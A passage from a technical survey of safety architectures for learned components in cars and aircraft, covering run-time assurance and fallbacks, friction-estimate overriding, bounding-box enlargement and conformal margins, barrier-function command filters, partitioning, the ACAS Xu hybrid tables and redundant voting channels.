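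Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. They made the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
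| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops. Neither protected design completed the route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because each run ended when the car braked to a halt. In a separate test of the request for a new plan, with another simulator and a different planner, the car drove around the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

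Ten runs per situation are very little evidence of safety on their own, so the claim depends on the proof, which assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. These assumptions suit a motorway with separated carriageways better than a street where pedestrians cross.

### Conventional stacks beside learned ones in production cars

Carmakers have begun to sell a related arrangement that uses two driving stacks, each a complete chain of software from sensing to control. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, has an end-to-end learned stack for the main driving task and a parallel conventional stack for redundancy and safety limits. It describes the conventional stack as safety-certified. NVIDIA offers the software for uses from supervised driver assistance to Level 4, at which the car drives itself within set conditions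 without needing a driver ready to take over. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports that a Level 4 version of the larger S-Class will also run the two stacks side by side.

A demonstration described in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) suggests that the car selects the safest and most comfortable of the paths the stacks propose. Sarah Tariq, who leads autonomous driving software at NVIDIA, said this is usually the learned stack's path.

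If that account is accurate, the arrangement differs from run-time assurance, in which a monitor leaves the learned function in control until safety requires a switch, regardless of comfort. A selector that weighs safety against comfort is harder to verify, because designers have to show that it never accepts a dangerous path for a smoother ride. They could avoid this problem by having the conventional stack reject unsafe paths first and letting comfort decide only among the rest.

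The protection also depends on what the stacks share. RoboHorizon reports that the whole system runs on a single chip and uses no laser scanner. A fault in that chip could stop both stacks, and poor visibility could affect both if they rely on the same cameras. NVIDIA says that the vehicle's underlying design includes different kinds of sensors and redundant hardware, which would reduce these risks. These accounts show that running a conventional stack beside a learned one is practical in a production car, but they come mostly from the developer and give no figure for how often the conventional stack catches the learned stack's errors.

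### When the vehicle cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of emergency braking, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying, perhaps by holding height and heading, and then land it at an airport. The controller must be dependable for the rest of the flight, not just for the few seconds that emergency braking takes.

Suppose a learned flight controller hands over to its fallback once in 100 flight hours, and the fallback then has to fly for an hour. To keep the probability of losing control at or below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the fallback may fail at most once in ten million hours (10⁻² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹). If the network handed over in every flight hour, the fallback alone would have to meet the 10⁻⁹ target.

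The recoverable region can also shrink during a flight. An aircraft on approach can usually abandon the landing and climb away, but only while it has enough speed, engine power, fuel and clear airspace. A monitor that checks only the approach path could switch as designed and still leave the fallback controller without a safe option.

Designers may provide several fallbacks, such as a climb, a holding pattern and a diversion to another airport. ASTM requires a scheme for choosing between them, and suggests ranking them by the risk of their outcomes. Fenn and colleagues warn that this choice generally involves deciding under uncertainty, so the decision logic might become a complex or even learned function. The wrapper would then be at least as hard to assure as the function inside it. They are more optimistic when designers can specify the decision logic precisely, because even a neural network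 that implements it may then be verifiable.

A person can also act as the fallback, but people take longer to respond. If the car in the earlier example relied on a driver who needs three seconds to react, the same time Pai allows a pilot, it would travel 60 metres before braking instead of 6. The switching distance would rise from 48 to 102 metres. The monitor would also have to check that the driver is watching the road.

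### Hazards of the switch itself

Switching can cause an accident even when both controllers work correctly. If the network is holding a gentle left turn and the fallback, which has just started, commands the wheels straight, the sudden change can destabilize the vehicle. ASTM requires designers to prevent such harmful transients and to have the fallback's output ready when it is selected. Designers can run the fallback continuously and have its output start from the last command that reached the actuators, or they can blend the two commands over a short period. Blending lengthens the switching delay, and the faulty command keeps some influence until the blending ends.

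Repeated switching is another danger. If the monitor used the same limit for switching to the safe controller and back, the vehicle could cross it many times a second, and alternating between two controllers can make the system unstable even if each is stable on its own. The pendulum's separate limits of 1 and 0.1 prevent this because the safe controller must bring the pendulum well inside the recoverable region before the network takes over again. A wider gap between the limits reduces switching but keeps the network out of use for longer.

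An unnecessary switch to the fallback can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway may be hit from behind. Suppose false alarms cause one emergency stop every ten hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a collision. The wrapper then causes one collision per 100,000 hours. If the network alone would cause fewer collisions than that, the wrapper makes the car less safe.

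Designers can reduce this risk with a graded response, as in the rover's speed limits or the throttle release in Synergistic Simplex. But a gentler response needs more distance, so the monitor has to start it earlier, which usually produces more false alarms. In the car example, a first response that brakes at 2 m/s² would have to begin 108 metres from the obstacle to stop the car without the emergency brakes.

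## Replacing or enlarging the output to keep it safe

When a wrapper switches to a simpler function, the vehicle loses whatever the learned component did better. Designers can avoid this by keeping the component in use and altering its output. Value overriding replaces an estimate only when its reported uncertainty is too high, while function modification corrects every output, for example by enlarging the box around each detected obstacle. Similarly, command filters change a dangerous control command just enough to make it safe.

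### Four ways to override a friction estimate

Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe four versions of value overriding. Their example is a platoon, in which vehicles follow each other closely under automatic control. The follower must keep enough distance to stop if the leader brakes hard. If tyre grip limits the leader's braking, its braking distance is

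v² / (2gμ),

where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between its tyres and the road. The more grip the leader has, the sooner it stops and the larger the gap the follower needs. The dangerous error is therefore an estimate of μ that is too low.

Without a friction estimate, designers have to assume the highest friction the leader could meet, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1. At 20 m/s, the leader would then stop in 18.5 metres. If the true friction is 0.6, roughly that of wet asphalt, the leader needs 34 metres to stop, so the gap could safely be about 15 metres shorter.

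Suppose a network estimates the friction at 0.6, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045. The uncertainty of a reported value is the probability that the true friction is higher. If designers accept an uncertainty of at most 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ while a driver is supervising, the four patterns work as follows:

- The uncertainty supervisor receives a single value and its uncertainty. The component might add a fixed margin of 0.2 and report 0.8, with an uncertainty of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. This exceeds 10⁻⁶, so the supervisor substitutes 1.1.
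- The safety margin selector receives the uncertainty of every possible value and chooses the lowest friction with an acceptable uncertainty. Here it chooses 0.81.
- The adaptive uncertainty supervisor changes the acceptable uncertainty with the situation. While a driver is supervising, it accepts the reported 0.8.
- The adaptive safety margin selector combines the full distribution with a changing limit. While a driver is supervising, it chooses 0.79.

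At 20 m/s, the safety margin selector shortens the required gap by 6.5 metres compared with the worst-case assumption, and its adaptive version shortens it by 7.2 metres. The uncertainty supervisor does not shorten the gap in this case because it can only accept or discard the reported value.

Groß and colleagues compared the patterns in a simulation of vehicles travelling at 60 to 80 km/h in varied weather, with a driver supervising half the time. They used the same two uncertainty limits.

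| Source of the friction value | Average gap with a 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap with a 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with a fixed uncertainty set during design | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

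The adaptive safety margin selector cut the average gap by 29% with the short reaction time and by 13% with the longer one. The ordinary version cut it by 27% and 12%, so adapting the limit added less than two percentage points.

The simulation calculated each uncertainty from the same distribution that it used to model the network's errors, so the estimates were correct by construction. The results therefore show what the patterns could gain if a real component's estimates were equally good. Accuracy also matters, since neither the supervisor nor the selector did better than the worst-case assumption with a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

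### Requirements for value overriding

Fenn and colleagues point out that value overriding depends on several conditions that designers would have to establish separately. One is that a safe value exists to substitute, and whether a value is safe depends on how the system uses it. A friction of 1.1 is cautious for the leader's braking but reckless for the follower's own braking, where the cautious choice is the lowest friction. Many perception outputs have no safe value. If a network is unsure whether there is a No Entry sign ahead, for example, neither answer is safe in every case.

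The uncertainty estimates must also be trustworthy, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Value overriding does not protect against a wrong answer that the network reports with high confidence. Moderate overconfidence is also dangerous. If the network's errors are spread 1.5 times as widely as it reports, the margin selector's value will be too low in about 8 of 10,000 cases, more than 700 times the intended limit of 10⁻⁶.

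Testing such a limit takes about three million independent estimates without a failure, by the same calculation as for failure-free hours. The limit is also per estimate, while safety targets are per hour. If a component made one estimate per second and the errors were independent, an uncertainty of 10⁻⁶ per estimate would allow about one dangerous value every 280 hours. Errors in successive estimates are probably related, which would change this figure. Groß and colleagues leave that relationship as an open problem.

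When a calculation uses several uncertain values, designers can divide the acceptable uncertainty among them, but each value then has a stricter limit, so the software overrides it more often. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying the pattern to the final result, such as the safe distance.

The adaptive versions also need to identify the situation correctly. In a car, that might mean recognising whether the driver is watching the road, which may itself require a learned component. ISO 26262 also prohibits designers from dividing driving situations so finely that the ASIL drops inappropriately.

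### The conflict with aviation's safety margins

One of aviation's eleven fail-safe techniques is to keep a margin for adverse conditions that nobody has defined or could foresee. Fenn and colleagues argue that adaptive overriding violates this principle because it accepts more uncertainty in exchange for performance when the risk seems low. Designers who reduce a worst-case margin would have to show that operating anywhere within the reduced margin is safe in all foreseeable conditions. Fenn and colleagues also warn of practical drift, in which small reductions in margin across aircraft, airports and air traffic control accumulate until operations are much riskier than those the regulator approved. They think adaptive overriding is unlikely to be acceptable in its current form, especially at higher DALs.

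Groß and colleagues want adaptive margins because they believe worst-case assumptions would make increasingly autonomous systems perform unacceptably, particularly in low-risk situations. Shorter gaps in a platoon, for example, would let a road carry more vehicles.

Their own simulation weakens the case for adaptive limits, since nearly all the benefit came from using the full distribution. A fixed limit would avoid trading safety for performance from one situation to the next, but it would not fully answer the aviation objection, because even the ordinary versions let the follower drive closer than the worst case allows.

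### How much to enlarge a box

Function modification does not need an uncertainty estimate from the network. The usual example is an obstacle detector whose boxes are slightly misplaced. A motion planner treats the space outside a box as empty, so any part of an obstacle that sticks out is a collision risk. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) defines a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box contains the box that a person or simulator drew around the pedestrian.

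Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculate how much a safety post-processor must enlarge each box to guarantee this. They start from intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of how well two boxes match:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them.

The IoU is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

The enlargement factor can be derived in one dimension. Suppose an object is 1 metre long, and the predicted box starts at the object's left end but is only a metres long. The overlap is a and the total length covered is 1, so the IoU is a. The centre of the box is a/2 from the left end of the object and 1 − a/2 from the right end. To reach the right end, the box must grow from a half-length of a/2 to one of 1 − a/2, so the factor is

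k = (1 − a/2) / (a/2) = 2/a − 1.

No other position requires a larger factor. The two boxes together cover at least the object's length, so an IoU of a or more means that the overlap is at least a metres long. Scaling the overlap about its centre by k always covers the object, even in the worst case, where the overlap is at one end. The predicted box contains the overlap and still contains it after both grow by the same factor, so the enlarged predicted box covers the object too.

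In two dimensions, the missing area may be spread over width and height or lie entirely in one direction. The second case is worse and leads to the same calculation. In the published theorem, the factor is (2 − a)/a, or 2/a − 1. Fenn and colleagues describe the factor as proportional to the IoU, but it falls as the IoU rises.

Schuster and colleagues also measured the factors that a detector needed to cover the width of cars in simulated driving images.

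| Minimum IoU | Guaranteed factor | Increase in area | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.5 times | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 2.3 times | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 3.4 times | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 9 times | 2.26 | 1.08 |

Choosing an enlargement factor from measurements instead of using the guaranteed one is risky, even though most boxes needed hardly any enlargement. For a minimum IoU of 0.5, the average factor plus six standard deviations was 1.78, but at least one car needed 2.26. The measurements also came from training images, on which a detector usually does better than on new ones.

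The theorem guarantees that the enlarged box covers the object only if the IoU of every detected object stays above the minimum in service. Developers still have to demonstrate this by testing, and they can measure the IoU only on images with known answers. If they choose a factor of 1.5 and the IoU of one box drops to 0.7, the enlarged box may leave part of the object uncovered.

### False obstacles and missed ones

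Enlarged boxes cover free space. Suppose a car will pass one metre from a parked vehicle that is 1.8 metres wide. With a factor of 1.5, the box extends 0.45 metres beyond the vehicle on each side and leaves 0.55 metres of clearance. With a factor of 3, it extends 1.8 metres on each side and blocks 0.8 metres of the car's path, so the car would brake or swerve even though its path is clear.

Planners usually keep some distance from obstacles, and designers can subtract this buffer from the enlargement. The size of the reduction depends on the widest object of that type. Schuster and colleagues use the diagonal of the largest car allowed in Germany, 7.43 metres, because a car may stand at an angle. A buffer of half a metre on each side lowers the enlargement factor only from 3 to 2.87. With an IoU of at least 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres would make enlargement unnecessary. These figures assume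 flat ground.

Enlargement cannot help when the network misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge. The IoU is then 0, and the formula's enlargement factor grows without limit as the IoU approaches 0. A false detection also has an IoU of 0, and enlarging its box only makes the false obstacle bigger. Fenn and colleagues therefore recommend combining the pattern with others, such as a self-checking pair of different detectors to reveal missed objects or a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs. Schuster and colleagues left missed objects and false detections to future work.

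### Margins calibrated on data

Researchers have since looked for smaller margins. *USC* (2022) describes training detectors to enclose objects, so their boxes need less enlarging afterwards. Most recent work uses conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the detector's errors on a separate set of calibration images. For each side of the box, developers record how far the object extends beyond it, then choose a margin that would have covered the intended share of cases. If new images resemble the calibration images, the enlarged boxes contain at least that share of objects.

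Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied this to a landing system that crops the image around the runway and then locates the runway's corners. If the crop cuts off two corners, the position estimate becomes unreliable. They aimed to fit 70% of runways fully inside the box. The four versions they tested achieved 74% to 77%, and the boxes grew by only 11% to 16% in each direction on average.

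The two original detectors scored 97% and 98% on a standard measure of detection quality, but about 1% when the measure also required the box to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57%. It lowered the standard score by one to four percentage points, partly because some enlarged boxes no longer matched the runway closely enough and counted as false detections.

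A system that crops up to 30% of runways falls far short of any aviation target, and higher coverage requires much more data. Zouzou and colleagues divide the permitted error equally among the four sides of the box. Under their formula, developers who want at most one failure in 100,000 boxes need at least 400,000 calibration images. With that minimum, the margin on each side would equal the largest error in the set. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it can hold even if the boxes often fail in fog.

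Other follow-ups vary the margins by side or by box. *TriCCOT* (2026), on detecting objects in space from a spacecraft, corrects each side separately, so it can shift boxes that are consistently off-centre as well as enlarge them. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) scales the margins by the detector's uncertainty about each box, because a fixed margin is needlessly wide for confident detections. The output then again depends on the network's own uncertainty estimates. Calibration keeps the average coverage at its target even if those estimates are poor, but a misplaced box with low estimated uncertainty will get too small a margin.

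In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) also calibrate the confidence threshold below which the software discards a box. A lower threshold keeps some objects that would otherwise be missed, but also more false detections. It can't recover an object for which the network never proposed a box. Their guarantee requires the calibration and operating images to come from the same distribution.

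### Filters for control commands

A command filter compares each command with a safety constraint. It passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest command that satisfies the constraint. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a quantity h that is positive when the vehicle is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

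where γ is a positive constant. The closer the vehicle gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall. At the edge itself, h may not fall at all, so a vehicle that starts inside the limits stays inside.

Take the car from the earlier example, which approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². If d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed, the distance left over after full braking is

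h = d − v²/(2 × 5).

If the network commands an acceleration u, the distance falls at the rate v and the braking distance changes at the rate vu/5. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu/5. With γ = 1 per second, the constraint becomes

u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

| Distance at 20 m/s | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
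| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the network commands braking of 1 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter increases it to 2.5 m/s², but it does not change a command of 3 m/s². The limit never requires more than 5 m/s², so the brakes can always deliver it. A real filter would need an extra margin for delays and measurement errors, as in the switching calculation.

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than a switch to emergency braking, and it avoids the sudden change between two controllers. Finding a suitable h is much harder for machines with many variables and limited actuators. Designers often derive h from a backup manoeuvre by calculating whether the machine could still complete it safely from its current state.

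Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on a modified F-16. The filter mixes the pilot's command with one from a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and increases the backup's share as the aircraft nears a limit. This saves computation compared with searching for the closest safe command. During five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration in 14 test scenarios.

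The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. The pilot briefly felt an acceleration a fraction of a g over the limit, because the filter limited only the commanded acceleration and its model of the aircraft's response was too simple. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down mildly as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the pilot less authority, but chose not to.

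The flights show that such a filter can work on a full-scale aircraft against a hostile operator. Fourteen successes are too few to estimate a useful failure rate, and the operator was a person rather than a neural network. The filter's guarantee applies to its mathematical model of the aircraft, and the small overshoots show that the model's accuracy also needs evidence.

### Criticality levels alone and in combination

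Groß, Schuster and their colleagues do not grade their patterns by criticality level, but the rules for assurance credit in aviation imply some limits.

| Pattern | Alone | In combination |
|---|---|---|
| Value overriding | Level D; level C only if the network itself meets level C | Up to level A inside a level A wrapper that does not rely on the reported uncertainty |
| Box enlargement | Level D; level C only if the network itself meets level C | Up to level A if an independent level A function protects against missed and badly misplaced objects |
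| Command filter | Up to level A for limits that a rule can express, with the filter at A and the network at C | Up to level A, with a fallback if the function must continue after the network stops |

Value overriding earns no credit because a confidently wrong estimate passes through, so the network's error alone can cause the failure. Box enlargement has the same weakness when the network misses an object. Fenn and colleagues write that the pattern may not be sufficient in a single channel, and they state in their York presentation that designers cannot use it there. In the combined designs, the wrapper or the independent function justifies the higher level. Overriding and enlargement can still be worth adding because they may reduce how often the fallback takes over.

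A command filter can receive safety credit because a dangerous command reaches the controls only if the filter also fails. In aviation, this credit depends on the filter's independence and on the regulator accepting a level C network in a level A function. In a car, if the filter meets the safety requirement by itself, a decomposition could assign ASIL D to the filter and QM to the network. If the filter gets the distance to an obstacle from a learned detector, the detector must meet the same level as the filter, and the filter will not protect against an obstacle the detector misses.

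## Partitioning resources and inputs

Monitors, fallbacks and filters protect against a network's errors only if the network cannot disrupt them, which is hard to ensure when they all run on one computer. Resource partitioning isolates components on a shared computer, so that a fault in one cannot disturb another's memory, timing, or input and output. Input partitioning instead sends different regions of the input to different channels, for example distant aircraft to one and nearby aircraft to another. Of the two, only resource partitioning can help a learned component qualify for a lower criticality level than its neighbours.

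### Keeping functions apart on one computer

Older aircraft had a separate computer for each major function. In integrated modular avionics, many functions run on shared computers, each in its own partition. The operating system gives every partition a region of memory, and the hardware blocks attempts to write outside it. Each partition also has fixed time windows in a repeating schedule, so a program stuck in an endless loop uses up only its own partition's time. A configuration file lists the devices and data channels that each partition may use. The aviation standard for such operating systems is ARINC 653.

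A hypervisor separates whole operating systems in a similar way. This suits learned components because their software usually needs Linux and large libraries not written to safety standards, while a monitor can run on a small real-time system. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and controls which processor cores, memory and devices each operating system can use. Nesti and colleagues, whose pendulum and rover use one, note that type-1 hypervisors contain little code and so offer attackers fewer targets. Using two computers instead would take up more space, add weight and use more power.

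### Interference through shared hardware

On a chip with several cores, programs in different partitions can run at the same time and compete for the same hardware. Suppose a monitor has a 3-millisecond window for each check, which normally takes 2 milliseconds, half of it spent waiting for data from memory. If a vision network on another core keeps the memory so busy that this wait triples, the check takes 4 milliseconds and the monitor misses its deadline, even though the network never accessed its data.

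A shared cache, the small fast memory close to the cores, can cause the same problem. As the network processes images, it pushes the monitor's data out of the cache, and the monitor must fetch it again from slower memory. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues use can reserve part of the cache for each side and limit its memory traffic. Designers still have to determine the worst-case interference that remains and make the monitor's time window long enough to allow for it.

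Accelerators, such as graphics processors, are harder to share. Nesti and colleagues point out that manufacturers design them to be fast on average, so their delays vary, especially when several networks use the same one. An urgent job may have to wait until a large one finishes. Many accelerators also bypass the processor's memory protection, so the chip needs another unit to restrict which addresses they can reach. If the monitor and fallback are conventional software, the simplest solution is to keep them off the accelerator.

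### The highest level present

Under DO-178C, developers can give programs on one computer different assurance levels only if they can show that the programs are properly partitioned. Otherwise, they must develop all of them to the highest level any of them requires. Suppose a computer runs a level A monitor, a level C network and a level D maintenance log. Without partitioning, all three need level A, because an error in any of them could corrupt the monitor. Developing the log to level A would be possible but expensive, and nobody knows how to do it for the network. A design that relies on a level A monitor therefore needs either partitioning or separate computers. The partitioning software also needs level A, because its failure would expose the monitor to errors in the other programs.

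ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars. Elements with different ASILs can share a computer if developers demonstrate freedom from interference, which means that no failure can spread from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. Otherwise, every element needs the highest ASIL present. The standard covers interference through timing, memory and the exchange of information, including lost, repeated and corrupted messages. Software can detect these message faults with counters and checksums.

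Freedom from interference is only part of the independence that ASIL decomposition requires, because two partitions on one chip can still fail together if they share a power supply or a clock.

Partitioning does not make the network's output correct. A network that misses a pedestrian still delivers its wrong output on time, in the right format and through a permitted channel, so partitions that are working as intended let it through. Partitioning protects neighbouring components from the network's faults, but any component that relies on the network's output needs a different safeguard against errors in that output.

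### A hybrid collision-avoidance system

The best-documented example of input partitioning is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. To avoid another aircraft horizontally, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the advisory in precomputed tables. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The tables occupy about 4 GB, but current avionics computers have only hundreds of megabytes of memory.

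Researchers had already shown that neural networks could approximate the tables in much less memory, but the networks sometimes give a different advisory. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore kept part of the tables:

- They trained the networks on every entry in the tables. Overfitting, normally a fault, was useful here because the tables already contain every case that the networks have to reproduce.
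- They divided the input space into boxes, with table entries at the corners.
- For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advisory at any point inside matches the table's advisory for at least one corner.
- They stored the table entries for every box where the proof failed.

In flight, a selector finds the box that contains the current input. It uses the stored entries if that box is one of those that failed, and the network otherwise. Bak and Tran (2022) concluded in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that networks approximating the tables are unsafe by themselves, which supports keeping such a safeguard.

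If N(b) is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in box b, and T(b) is the set at its corners, the property to prove is

N(b) ⊆ T(b).

In 87% of boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory. In the rest, it can give any of the corner advisories. The researchers first used a fast verification tool, which took about 15 minutes per design and can prove the property but leaves some boxes undecided. Slower, more precise tools then took 48 to 63 hours to check those boxes.

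Damour and colleagues verified 304,000 boxes, all for a single pair of aircraft speeds and no vertical separation. They chose speeds they considered the worst case in most situations. Covering every pair of speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that a design with layers of equal width needed 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the stored table entries, and that its networks agreed with the tables in 95.4% of cases. A design with narrowing layers needed 218 MB and 39 kB, with 95.8% agreement. The stored entries cover only one pair of speeds. If the networks failed equally often on the other pairs, the first design would need about 20 MB for stored entries.

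The network sizes are less certain. One equal-width network has about 13,300 parameters, or 53 kB at four bytes each, so 45 such networks would need 2.4 MB. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives about 3 MB for an earlier set of 45. The 122 MB figure may therefore cover many more networks or reflect a less compact file format.

### Why input partitioning gives no relief in level

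The table entries protect against the network's errors only in the boxes where the selector uses them. Everywhere else, the network's output is the system's output. Suppose the selector sends 95% of inputs to a learned channel that fails once in 100,000 demands, and 5% to a table that fails once in ten million. The total failure probability per demand is

0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶.

This is barely better than using the learned channel alone, and a perfect table would hardly improve it. To get below one failure in a million, designers would have to send about 91% of inputs to the table. A monitor can do much better because a dangerous output then requires both the network and the monitor to fail.

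The shares in this calculation are of the inputs met in service, and may differ greatly from shares of the table. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the advisories in the tables are "clear of conflict", which is easy for a network to learn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five networks from the earlier set. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that need a turn. A hybrid based on these networks would have to use the table much more often in dangerous encounters than the networks' overall agreement with the tables suggests.

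Fenn and colleagues conclude that input partitioning is effectively a single-channel design. An error in one channel can by itself cause a failure in that channel's region, and so can a selector that sends an input to the wrong channel. Every channel and the selector therefore inherit the function's full level. If one channel stops, the system also loses the function in that region. The stored entries in the hybrid design cannot replace a failed network because they cover only the boxes where the network's proof failed.

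For high criticality levels, Fenn and colleagues want strong evidence that the selector routes every input correctly and that the network is correct wherever the selector uses it. The conventional channel must also be correct against a validated specification. Even for ACAS Xu, agreement with the tables may not be enough to show that the conventional channel is correct. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables violate several safety properties that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks, so either the properties or the tables need correcting.

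Christensen and colleagues argue that a hybrid can satisfy some of EASA's assurance objectives by construction, even if its network is poor. They compare the network with the reference table at every grid point and store a correction wherever the network is wrong. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a test on sample images, and it addresses EASA's concern that methods for the hardest objectives are missing. But it does not lower the assurance level the network must meet, and EASA currently excludes networks at levels A and B. The pattern alone can therefore serve level D, or level C if the network itself meets level C. For more critical functions, Fenn and colleagues expect designers to combine the pattern with run-time assurance, a backup or triple redundancy.

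### Whether the learned channel is worth having

If the conventional channel has to be correct, designers could often use it for every input and leave out the network. Fenn and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the networks in the hybrid design save memory and power. Later work makes the memory argument look weaker.

Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. One avoids collisions horizontally and the other vertically. The last column of the table gives the size of a plain list that stores one byte, the correct advisory, for every grid point. (One MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

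| System | Grid points | Share the networks get right | Size of the hybrid | Size of a plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X tables. This makes the savings look very large, because the simplified systems have far fewer states and the horizontal one fixes both aircraft at the same speed. The hybrids round each input to the nearest grid point and return only an advisory, so a plain list would give exactly the same answers in less memory. The researchers say more compact storage could shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB, but a list with half a byte per advisory would still be slightly smaller, at 17.4 MiB. A network might save more in the full system, where a plain list would be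 much longer, but they did not test this.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the real ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. These diagrams test the input one bit at a time and merge branches that lead to the same result. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the compressed version gives the same advisory as the original for every entry. They cite at least 65 MB for networks with stored table entries. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, while the networks took 72 to 514.

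Part of this saving comes from leaving out the scores that the original tables hold for every advisory. ACAS Xu combines these scores when it meets several aircraft at once, so the diagrams work only for encounters with a single aircraft. A network that estimates the scores could be useful in encounters with several, but the proof by Damour and colleagues covers only the choice of advisory, so their guarantee does not extend to those encounters either.

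The case for a learned component is stronger in perception, because a conventional channel may work only in part of the domain. For example, conventional software could locate the No Entry signs at mapped airports, and a network could look for them elsewhere. This might reduce the number of missed signs, and the selector would need only a list of mapped airports. But the network would still work alone at unmapped airports. Developers also can't prove where it is correct, because no reference table contains the right answer for every camera image.

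## Comparing and voting between channels

When there is no reference for the right answer, designers can have two or more channels compute the answer separately and compare the results. Each channel performs the whole function, unlike a monitor, which is usually simpler than the component it checks. Comparison reveals an error only if at least one channel avoids it, so the effectiveness of these patterns depends on how different the channels are.

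### Pairs, dual pairs and majorities

In a self-checking pair, a comparator passes the output only if two channels agree. If they disagree, it cannot determine which one is wrong, so it blocks both outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

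A dual self-checking pair has four channels in two pairs. When the comparator silences one pair, the other takes over. Koopman (2025), in *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns*, treats it as using redundancy both to detect faults and to keep the function available.

In two-out-of-three voting, a voter passes any output on which at least two of three channels agree, so one wrong channel does not interrupt the function. If the voter then excludes that channel, the remaining two work as a self-checking pair, and their next disagreement stops the function. The voter also has to withhold the output if all three channels differ.

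In N-version design, separate teams write the channels from one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. A system with two versions and a comparator stops safely when the versions disagree, while a system with three versions and a voter continues as long as two agree.

The catalogue by Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki gives these ranges for industrial systems:

| Pattern | After one wrong output | After another channel fails | SIL range | Faults covered |
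|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking pair | Stops | Already stopped | 3–4 | Random hardware; also systematic if the channels use different types of core |
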